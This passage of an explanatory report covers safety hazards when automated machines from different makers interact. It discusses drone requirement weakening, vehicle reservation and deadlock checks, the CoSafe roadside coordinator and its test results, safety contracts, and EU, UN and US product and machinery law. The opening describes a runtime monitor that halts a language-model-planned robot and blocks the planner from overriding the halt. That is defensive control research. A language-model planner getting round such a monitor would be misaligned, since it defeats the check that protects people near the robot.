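That interlock does not help a robot that is already in the doorway when the alarm sounds, and a badly chosen one could keep the robot there. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a runtime monitor for robots whose actions a language model plans. The monitor checks safety conditions before and after each action, halts the robot if any condition fails, and then rejects every further action so that the planner cannot override the halt. If the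 hospital gave this monitor the rule that the robot must never be in a fire doorway during an alarm, the monitor would halt the robot in the doorway and then reject the command to leave.

### One authority for each actuator

Designers can also let only one controller command each valve, motor or brake. In the house with the sprinklers, a water controller could operate the main valve. The leak detector would send it a request to close the valve, but the controller would keep the valve open while the sprinklers were running. *SafeOrchestrate* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for devices from different makers, in which one layer of software turns a person's stated goal into commands and checks them before any device acts.

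Sending all requests for a valve through a single controller prevents two controllers from issuing contradictory commands to it, as long as no other route to the valve exists. A resident can still close it by hand. The controller also needs a rule for choosing between requests.

### Fixed priorities

The simplest rule is a fixed order of priority. It takes almost no computing time, and an engineer can check it in advance. It suits the sprinklers, because a fire is nearly always worse than a flood.

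A fixed priority order works less well when the better choice depends on the circumstances. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone carrying an organ for transplant. One function flies it to the hospital, and another lands it when the battery runs low. If landing always has priority, the drone may land and lose the organ when the hospital is only a minute away. If delivery always has priority, the drone may crash trying to reach a hospital beyond its range.

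### Weakening a requirement during operation

Chu and colleagues instead relax one or both requirements by the least amount that removes the conflict. The designer specifies the original and the weakest acceptable version of each requirement. In their test, the drone originally had to land when its battery fell below 40 percent, and the lowest acceptable threshold was 20 percent. They did not allow the delivery deadline to be relaxed.

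The method measures how well the drone meets a requirement by its smallest margin over a period. If the drone must stay above 5 m and flies at 6, 3 and then 5.5 m, its smallest margin is −2 m. Lowering the limit to just under 3 m is the smallest change that would make this flight acceptable.

When two functions conflict, a program predicts the drone's movement and battery charge and looks for the commands and weaker requirements that

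minimise Δ₁ + Δ₂, subject to R₁′ and R₂′ both holding over the predicted flight

R₁′ and R₂′ are the weakened requirements, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the resulting increases in margin. If no acceptable combination exists, the program falls back on one function's command.

Chu and colleagues compared this with fixed priorities in 200 simulated flights. Half involved the organ drone, and half involved a surveillance drone that had to stay inside a boundary while another drone chased it. In both cases, weakening satisfied the two requirements better overall. With the organ drone, the average margin was negative under both methods, because the drone could not land and keep flying at the same time.

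Chu and colleagues also expected weakening to give a stronger guarantee of the minimum requirements, but it did not. The surveillance drone sometimes reached a position where it could no longer avoid the boundary. Its worst margin there was −22.26, compared with −46.26 under fixed priorities. They therefore recommend fixed priorities for functions such as emergency braking, where even a small loss of performance is unacceptable.

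The calculation took 0.28 seconds on average, and the drone's controller updated every 0.5 seconds, so a more complicated conflict might take too long to resolve. The program also had access to the two requirements and full control of the drone. A hospital could use the method only if the robot's maker and the alarm installer disclosed their requirements and accepted changes to them.

### Reservations

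Machines that share a floor can reserve space before they enter it. In a common system for factory vehicles, each vehicle requests the next stretches of its route and moves only if no other vehicle has a conflicting reservation. The first vehicle to request a space gets it, and local rules govern traffic in difficult places such as narrow corridors.

Bonetti and colleagues compared this system with three that plan further ahead. Each cell in the table gives completed tasks per hour, then the number of deadlocks.

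| Method | Small factory, 5 vehicles | Medium factory, 10 vehicles | Large one-way factory, 20 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-come reservations with local rules | 188; 4 | 255; 5 | 338; 1 |
| Earlier system that predicts conflicts and assigns precedence | 194; 4 | 264; 8 | 337; 1 |
| Planning by priority only | 196; 7 | 258; 11 | 338; 2 |
| Joint planning of all routes | 208; 3 | 283; 4 | 341; 1 |

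Joint planning did best, and the comparison probably understates its advantage. The task rates leave out time that vehicles spent in unresolved deadlocks, and the reservation and priority-only systems had no automatic way to resolve them. The joint planner could usually reroute blocked vehicles, but staff had to move them by hand when no route existed. Bonetti and colleagues also ran their system on real vehicles in an automated factory.

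Reserving too far ahead also slows traffic. When the joint planner reserved ten seconds of each route instead of six, the small factory's rate fell from 208 to 199 tasks an hour. If a vehicle slowed for an obstacle, everything it had reserved stayed closed to the others.

Reservations prevent collisions but not necessarily deadlocks. Suppose four one-way lanes, each with room for two vehicles, form a ring around a block. Seven vehicles can circulate because there is always a free place to move into. If an eighth enters and the vehicle at the front of each lane needs the next lane, none of them can move, even though each reservation was valid when the vehicle made it.

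In *OpenRing*, Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) add a check that blocks only moves and route changes that would close such a ring. The check works with any route planner. They tested it with three planners on eight simulated floors. When vehicles had to keep to the planned order at crossings, 80 of 126 runs deadlocked without the check and none did with it.

The check cannot prevent every deadlock, because vehicles can also wait for a late vehicle that is ahead of them in the planned order, even when there is plenty of free space. OpenRing therefore lets the planned order lapse after ten seconds. In a simulated hall, the usual roundabout rule, which gives priority to vehicles already circulating, caused a deadlock in every run. Vehicles whose exit was full waited on the roundabout until the waiting vehicles formed a closed ring.

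OpenRing's guarantee limits traffic flow. If vehicles may stop at any time and must never get stuck in a crossing, the flow through a lane cannot exceed

B / T

where B is the number of vehicles the lane can hold and T is the shortest time needed to drive through it. A lane with two places and a travel time of eight seconds can carry at most 15 vehicles a minute. OpenRing also needs at least two places in every lane, and it guarantees that traffic keeps moving but does not limit how long one particular vehicle may wait.

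### Tie-breaking

Two machines can stall because they follow the same yielding rule. Suppose two robots reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and each has the rule "if another robot is waiting, let it go first". Both wait, and because neither moves, both keep waiting.

A more complicated rule does not necessarily help. Let x₁ and x₂ describe what each robot detects from its own side, and let f be the rule that turns this into a command. If the situation is perfectly symmetrical, x₁ = x₂, so

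f(x₁) = f(x₂)

One robot has to go while the other waits, but identical rules give both robots the same command when their information is identical. If they carry it out identically, the next situation is symmetrical too.

*The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) proves that when two robots have symmetrical collision avoidance, either both are in deadlock or neither is. In the model from *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019), two robots stall exactly at their safety distance, in line with their goals. Because such exact alignment is rare, a small random movement can end the stall. A rule such as "wait if another robot is near" causes stalls over a much wider range of positions.

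A shared rule for which robot goes first ends the stall. Each robot could have a number, with the lower number going first, much as aircraft collision avoidance units use identification numbers to decide which has priority. *Multi-Robot Local Motion Planning Using Dynamic Optimization Fabrics* (2023) ranks robots by how close they are to their goals, or at random if the situation is perfectly symmetrical. Robots that all use the same ranking rule and have each other's positions and goals don't need to exchange messages about who goes first.

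It also helps to break the tie early. Suppose two robots of length l are each a distance d from the point where their paths cross. The first has to travel d + l to clear the point completely, while the second must travel no more than d in that time. The first must therefore be faster by a factor of at least

(d + l) / d = 1 + l/d

For robots 1 m long, the factor is 1.25 at a distance of 4 m and 2 at 1 m. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) uses the limiting factor of 2 to determine how much a robot should change its speed.

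All of this requires a shared rule. If one company's cars yield to the vehicle on the right and another's yield to whichever vehicle arrived first, two cars that meet at an intersection might both go at once or both wait.

### Four classes of vehicle cooperation

SAE J3216, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, sorts cooperation between vehicles into four classes. The table applies these classes, as defined in *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023), to the narrow street in Austin where a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab blocked each other.

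| Class | What the vehicles receive | Possible use in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| A: Status-sharing | Information about the present | Each car reports its position and what its sensors detect |
| B: Intent-sharing | Another vehicle's planned actions | The Waymo announces that it will reverse |
| C: Agreement-seeking | Proposals and replies | The cars agree that the Zoox will go first |
| D: Prescriptive | Instructions from an authorised party | A road operator directs the Waymo to reverse |

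Status-sharing would not have helped much, since the cars could presumably detect each other. Intent-sharing gives the receiving car time to adapt, but *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that the receiver need not accept the information and that the sender carries out its plan regardless. If two cars both announced that they would wait, they would still need a rule for who goes first.

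Agreement-seeking cooperation can settle the order in which vehicles proceed. According to *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023), vehicles can negotiate which of them will occupy a piece of road at a particular time, in effect reserving it. They can agree explicitly or infer agreement from changes in each other's plans. Prescriptive cooperation needs no agreement, but someone must have the authority to give instructions.

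J3216 only classifies cooperation. Other SAE standards cover the messages. *Communication Technologies for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) lists J2735, which describes a basic safety message, and J3186, which deals with sharing information about manoeuvres.

### CoSafe

*COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSafe, a system that applies prescriptive cooperation only to cars in danger. It uses a roadside unit, a computer with sensors and a radio link to nearby cars. Each connected car sends the unit its position, heading, speed, planned path and a processed overhead view of its surroundings. The unit combines these with its own sensor data and predicts movements over the next three seconds.

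It then checks for four hazards:

- **Collision:** a car's predicted outline, enlarged by a safety margin, overlaps another road user's at the same moment.
- **Stop signal:** a car is about to pass a red light or stop sign without stopping.
- **Deadlock:** stationary cars are waiting for each other in a closed loop of a wait-for graph.
- **Stalling:** a car is standing still without a stop signal or another vehicle to wait for.

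For each unsafe car, the unit generates possible paths from a library of typical manoeuvres and adds one in which the car brakes. It removes paths that would leave the road or hit something it does not control, but always keeps the braking path. Each remaining path has a cost, which is higher if it departs from the car's intended route or passes close to others. The unit then chooses one path cᵢ for each car i to

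minimise Σ Jᵢ(cᵢ), with no conflict between any two chosen paths

where Jᵢ is the cost. Suppose two cars are approaching a crossing, and for each of them driving on costs 0.2, slowing down costs 0.5 and braking to a stop costs 2. If the unit chose the cheapest path for each car separately, both would drive on and collide. The cheapest safe combination is for one to drive on and the other to slow down, at a total cost of 0.7. Normally the car that would reach the shared space first has priority, and the unit keeps to that decision so that the cars do not keep changing places.

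The unit sends new paths only to the unsafe cars. The others follow their own software, and the unit treats them as moving obstacles. Carmakers don't have to change their driving software, but they must add the connection and a switch that accepts the unit's path.

### Results with seven driving systems

Wang and colleagues tested CoSafe on 46 simulated routes, each with two to eight automated cars as well as other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. They ran each driving system with and without protection. The driving score is the share of the route the cars completed, multiplied by a penalty for violations, and a perfect score is 100.

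| Driving system | Type | Driving score without and with CoSafe | Violations without and with CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Learned from sensor data to path | 71 → 92 | 34 → 3 |
| UniAD | Learned from sensor data to path | 35 → 79 | 159 → 15 |
| VAD | Learned from sensor data to path | 31 → 82 | 144 → 11 |
| LMDrive | Language model | 64 → 88 | 52 → 14 |
| CoDriving | Cars share sensor data | 68 → 92 | 48 → 5 |
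| CoLMDriver | Cars negotiate through language models | 80 → 91 | 27 → 7 |
| Autoware | Separate modules | 43 → 79 | 28 → 5 |

Total violations fell by 87.80 percent, from 492 to 60. The driving score rose by an average of 70.03 percent, with gains ranging from 14 percent for CoLMDriver to 165 percent for VAD. UniAD and VAD accounted for over 60 percent of the original violations and improved a great deal, but violations also fell by 82 percent across the other five systems combined.

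Three of the systems could also run with ARGUS, an earlier program that protects each car separately. Across those three, ARGUS reduced collisions but increased deadlocks from 14 to 40, while CoSafe reduced deadlocks to eight. For VAD, however, CoSafe increased deadlocks from one to five while reducing collisions from 133 to six. CoSafe cannot make cars reverse, so cars that are already too close may have to stop and stay there.

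Further tests with TCP show which parts of CoSafe matter.

| Condition | All violations | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 34 | 21 | 4 |
| CoSafe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Path chosen separately for each unsafe car | 83 | 82 | 1 |
| Fixed priority by expected order of arrival | 22 | 18 | 2 |
| Random waiting times | 40 | 26 | 8 |
| No checks for deadlock or stalling | 13 | 2 | 9 |
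| Roadside sensors only, with no data from the cars | 25 | 14 | 5 |
| Instructions half a second late | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 30 percent of instructions lost | 8 | 3 | 2 |

Random waiting can settle a tie between two robots at a doorway, but here it did worse than using no protection. Moving cars need compatible paths as well as a decision about which goes first.

### Partial participation

It is unclear how well CoSafe would work if only some automated cars took part. In the test that Wang and colleagues call a "mixed deployment", cars on the same route ran three different driving systems, but all the cars were connected. Violations fell from 79 to 17, which is good evidence that CoSafe can coordinate different makers' software, but nobody varied the share of connected cars.

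The system may still bring some benefit when only some cars are connected, because the unit can redirect one car even if the other is not connected, and that is often enough to avoid a collision. If one car in five took part and the cars mixed at random, at least one car would be connected in 36 percent of pairs (1 − 0.8²). However, the unit would have to predict the other car's path instead of receiving it, and the test that used only roadside sensors suggests that losing the cars' data removes much of the benefit.

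### Safety contracts

A safety contract states what a component guarantees and what it needs from others for the guarantee to hold. The components are compatible if each one's needs are covered by the guarantees of the rest.

Suppose the contract for the hospital's robot guarantees that it will leave a fire doorway within three seconds of receiving an alarm signal, provided no person is in its way. The alarm's contract guarantees that it will send the signal within half a second of detecting smoke, and the door would reach the robot four seconds after detection. The robot leaves within 3.5 seconds, so the door doesn't hit it. If the hospital installed a new alarm that took two seconds to send the signal, the robot could take five seconds to leave, and a program comparing the contracts could report the problem before a fire.

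*WAP* (2021) describes a version called Conditional Safety Certificates. Safety experts check and issue each certificate in advance, but it contains several guarantees with different conditions. When the systems meet, they evaluate these conditions using evidence collected during operation. The robot might guarantee three seconds with a light load and only six with a heavy one.

A contract is useful only if something can check it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor can detect a broken assumption only if an interface gives it the relevant information. If the door has no position sensor, for example, the monitor can't detect that it now closes in two seconds.

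No published field trial appears to have tested such contracts between robots or vehicles from different makers. The nearest evidence is *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), which tested a related idea in simulation and on real drones. Each protected function had a fast, uncertified controller and a slower, certified one that took over when safety was at risk. The drones stayed safe even when third-party components had faults. This supports using monitors inside one machine, but it does not show that contracts between machines work. In a later version, *SOTER on ROS* (2020), engineers still had to combine the decisions of several monitors by hand.

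### The risks of another layer

Perrow's objection to extra safeguards also applies to coordinators, because each coordinator adds an interface and can become a common point of failure. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilience in computer-controlled physical systems, warns that network congestion or unexpected interactions between updates can spread and have physical effects.

The results suggest that losing a coordinator need not be disastrous if the machines can operate without it. When Lin and colleagues switched off the route planner partway through a simulated run, the vehicles kept moving and delivered 29 loads a minute instead of 31. But the central program that performed OpenRing's safety check was still running, and they leave its removal to future work. A car that receives no instruction from CoSafe follows its own plan, so an outage should leave it about as safe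 as before, unless makers came to rely on the unit and made their cars less cautious.

A coordinator that gives bad instructions is more dangerous than one that stops giving instructions. When CoSafe chose each car's path separately, violations rose to 83, more than twice as many as without protection. Even in normal operation, about one intervention in six was unnecessary by Wang and colleagues' measure. These problems are a good reason to prefer separation where practical and to test the effects of a coordinator's mistakes as thoroughly as the effects of its absence, but they do not outweigh the large reductions in deadlocks and collisions in these simulations.

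Average results also hide failures that affect many machines at once. The power cut that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco would also have shut down any roadside units without backup power, at the moment when the traffic signals failed and the cars most needed help.

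## Duties under standards and product law

The law makes someone responsible for identifying hazards between automated systems only in some settings. A hospital's delivery robot can block a fire door, for example, and someone has to notice this before anyone can separate or coordinate the two. In a factory, whoever joins several machines into one production line must check the whole line. On the road, each carmaker is responsible for its own cars. In a home, each maker must consider how its product and others might affect each other, but usually nobody has to check how the products work together.

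### Production lines

Two international standards give the integrator a formal role. ISO 10218-2, revised in 2025, covers industrial robot applications and robot cells. ISO 11161 covers integrated manufacturing systems, in which several machines work together. The maker of a robot arm handles the safety of the arm, and the integrator handles the safety of the whole installation, including the connections between the machines' controls. The integrator can be an engineering firm, one of the makers or the factory itself.

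These standards are voluntary, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), imposes a similar duty by law. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive that treats combined machines in much the same way. Under Article 3, several machines count as one machine if, "in order to achieve the same end", they are arranged and controlled to "function as an integral whole".

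A packing line might combine a robot arm, a conveyor and a wrapping machine from three makers. An engineering firm that assembles and sells the line is the line's manufacturer, even though it made none of the machines. If a food company assembles the line for its own use, the food company is the manufacturer.

The manufacturer must assess the risks of the whole line, and Annex III expressly includes risks from interactions between the machines. The stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. For example, if the conveyor could push boxes against someone freeing a hand from the robot arm, the emergency stop would have to stop the conveyor too. The manufacturer then signs a declaration that the line meets the requirements, and keeps the technical documents for at least ten years.

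In most cases, the manufacturer assesses its own product. The regulation lists only six categories of product that always need an outside assessment, including safety components with machine-learning behaviour that can evolve. A production line does not need one just because it combines several machines.

Requirements for AI in machinery are still changing. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them to the regulation. They will matter for devices such as automatic collision avoidance systems. The starting date of the Machinery Regulation has not changed.

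### Machines with different purposes

The hospital's robot and fire door probably do not count as one machine, because they serve different purposes (the robot delivers medicines and the door holds back smoke) and nobody has arranged them to work as a whole. Therefore, no one is the manufacturer of the combination.

The robot's maker still has duties that could prevent the accident. Under Article 8, a machine must be safe in conditions that its maker can reasonably foresee, which for a hospital robot include fire doors. Annex III also requires that connecting another device to a machine does not create a hazardous situation. This covers the robot's radio link to the lift but not the door, which has no link to the robot and affects it only by swinging into its path.

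A 1989 EU directive on health and safety at work, 89/391/EEC, requires the hospital, as an employer, to assess the risks to its workers, whether or not the machines involved form an assembly. The hospital would have to consider how the robot could endanger its nurses during a fire. The directive is about workers, but a thorough assessment would probably reveal the danger to patients as well.

### Automated vehicles

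The Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles, and two companies' robotaxis on the same street would not count as an assembly anyway. The main new rules for robotaxis come from the United Nations. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum voted twice on identical requirements because countries belong to two treaties.

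| | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
| Votes in favour | More than half of the 62 parties, unanimously | 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China |
| Effect | Countries recognise each other's approvals | Each country makes its own rules, without mutual recognition |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Adopted, but without effect in a country until that country acts |

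The United Nations (2026) sent draft Regulation No. 185 to the parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object within six months, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. The other version will probably take longer to have an effect. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that it depends on each country's own procedures, and Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada to update its standards only in the coming years.

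The rules contain few fixed tests. According to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the maker's safety management, monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. Sidley quotes the draft's requirement that an automated car's driving "shall not cause a collision", and notes that there are no numerical performance requirements. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs allows normal interaction with other road users but not unreasonable disruption of traffic.

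These duties apply in general terms to encounters between different makers' cars, since another company's robotaxi is presumably a road user like any other. They are hard to apply when both cars contribute to a collision or a standoff, because each maker could blame the other's car. An authority that approves one maker's system has no obvious reason to test it with another maker's, and countries that recognise the approval would not repeat the assessment.

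According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, the forum left some relevant topics for later, including connectivity and external signals. Cars from different makers would need one or the other to announce their plans or agree on who goes first. The monitoring requirement could help sooner because makers must investigate and report safety-relevant events, and an authority that received reports from both makers could compare them.

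In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall for a safety-related defect. The legal definition of a defect includes poor performance but does not specifically mention encounters between automated vehicles. A robotaxi that often hit another company's robotaxis could well be defective under this definition. A defect would be harder to prove if both cars drove well among human drivers. NHTSA's crash reports also rarely show whether the other car was automated.

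NHTSA asked for comments on the draft UN rules through the Federal Register. In July 2026 it also began to update its guidance on automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), but that guidance is voluntary. Each maker applies the industry standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to its own car, so they do not cover interactions between different makers' cars.

### Consumer products

Most household appliances fall outside the Machinery Regulation, which excludes those covered by EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation, has applied since 13 December 2024 and covers consumer products that have no specific EU safety law. According to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/988/EU*, it also applies to products that have their own EU safety law, but only for aspects that law does not cover.

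Article 5 allows companies to sell only safe products. Eduverse's *The general safety requirement and its assessment* reproduces Article 6, which requires a safety assessment to consider, among other things, the product's effect on other products if it is reasonably foreseeable that people will use them together, "including the interconnection of those products". The assessment must also consider the effect of other products on the one being assessed. The maker of a leak detector should therefore consider how the detector and fire sprinklers might affect each other.

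The duty still applies to one product at a time. If shops sold 50 models each of connected heaters, window openers and locks, there would be 125,000 possible combinations (50³). No maker could test them all, and the regulation does not require it. A maker can reasonably consider types of product, such as "anything that might send an automatic command to open", but this will not reveal a problem that depends on three particular models or on the layout of a room.

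A different law determines who pays when someone is hurt. The Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The new directive covers products that reach the market after that date, so the 1985 rules will still apply to most devices already in people's homes.

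Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to a summary by the European Parliament, courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect that other products used with the product could have on it, including through a connection between them. The 1985 directive does not list this factor, although it does require courts to consider all the circumstances.

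### A heater, a window opener and a lock

In this hypothetical case, a householder in an EU country buys a heater, a motorised window opener and a window lock from three makers after the new directive takes effect. She connects them through a home automation app and writes a rule that turns off the heater, unlocks the window and opens it if the living room is warmer than 27°C.

One afternoon, the heater and the sun together warm the room past 27°C, and the window opens. A visitor's three-year-old climbs out and breaks an arm, even though all three products and the app have worked as their makers intended.

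The householder is the integrator in practice, because she chose the products and wrote the rule. Whether she has an integrator's legal duties depends on how the law classes the devices. If the opener and the lock are household appliances, the Machinery Regulation does not apply to them. If they are machinery, her rule arguably makes them an assembly, because it controls both to cool the room. A literal reading of Article 3 would then make her a manufacturer, because the definition includes people who make machinery for their own use.

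Legislators probably did not mean to require a householder to write a risk assessment for a window. Article 18 exempts non-professionals who substantially modify their own machines for their own use, but it contains no explicit exemption for those who combine machines. A professional installer who set up the same rule would have a weaker argument for exemption.

The makers could foresee different parts of the accident.

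| Supplier | What it could foresee | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Heater maker | The heater will warm a room that has other temperature-controlled devices | Few, since warming the room is the heater's purpose |
| Window opener maker | People will open windows automatically when a room is hot, sometimes with children present | Limit how far the window opens without a person's approval |
| Lock maker | Rules will unlock windows that parents want locked | Require a person to confirm each unlocking |
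| App maker | People will write rules that combine heating, windows and locks | Warn about rules that unlock and open a window |

The opener's maker has the clearest responsibility. Even without knowing about the heater or the lock, it can recognise that a window that opens by itself is dangerous to a small child. Limiting how far the window opens would prevent the accident with any combination of products, though it would also let in less air. The app's maker can see the whole rule, and software such as Knox can check rules for conflicts, but the app might not have information about the window's height or the child's visit.

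To win compensation from one of these companies, the child's family would have to prove that its product was defective, that the child was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. They would not have to prove that the company was careless. They could argue that people are entitled to expect a motorised window not to open wide without warning, and that a limit on the opening would have kept the child inside. The maker could reply that the lock was there to protect children and that the householder chose to override it.

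The directive makes some of this easier to prove. If the family presented a plausible case, a court could order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as design documents or device logs. If the maker refused, the court would have to presume a defect, although the maker could still try to disprove it. The court would also have to presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and the family showed that the defect or link was likely.

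If two products were defective and both contributed to the fall, either maker could be liable for the full amount, so the family would not have to work out each company's share of the blame. The householder's rule would not reduce what the makers owed the child, because the householder wrote it, not the child. If the householder had fallen instead, a court could reduce her compensation if she was at fault in writing the rule.

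The app could also be a defective product. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) reports that the directive treats software developers as manufacturers, and Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) lists stand-alone software and online software services among the products the directive covers. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so the family might have no claim under the directive if the householder had used a volunteer project's app.

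The family would fare worst if a court found that every product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. They would then have no claim under the directive against any of the companies, even though the products were dangerous in combination. They could still sue the householder for negligence under national law, but she might have been no better able than the makers to foresee what happened.

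### Compliance

These laws and standards establish who has a duty, but they are weak evidence of how often people carry it out or whether doing so prevents injuries. No court can yet have applied the new liability directive, because it covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The Machinery Regulation is also too new to have a record, although factories have worked under similar rules for assemblies since the 2006 directive. Comparing accidents on lines with and without a proper assessment would provide better evidence.

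Under Article 45 of the Machinery Regulation, a member state that finds a machine dangerous must have the company correct, withdraw or recall it, even if the machine meets all the requirements. This could help with interaction hazards that nobody foresaw, but only after an authority learned of them and decided which product to change.

Member states must send the European Commission accident data every five years, but the regulation organises the data by category of machinery, so an entry may not show that a second machine was involved.
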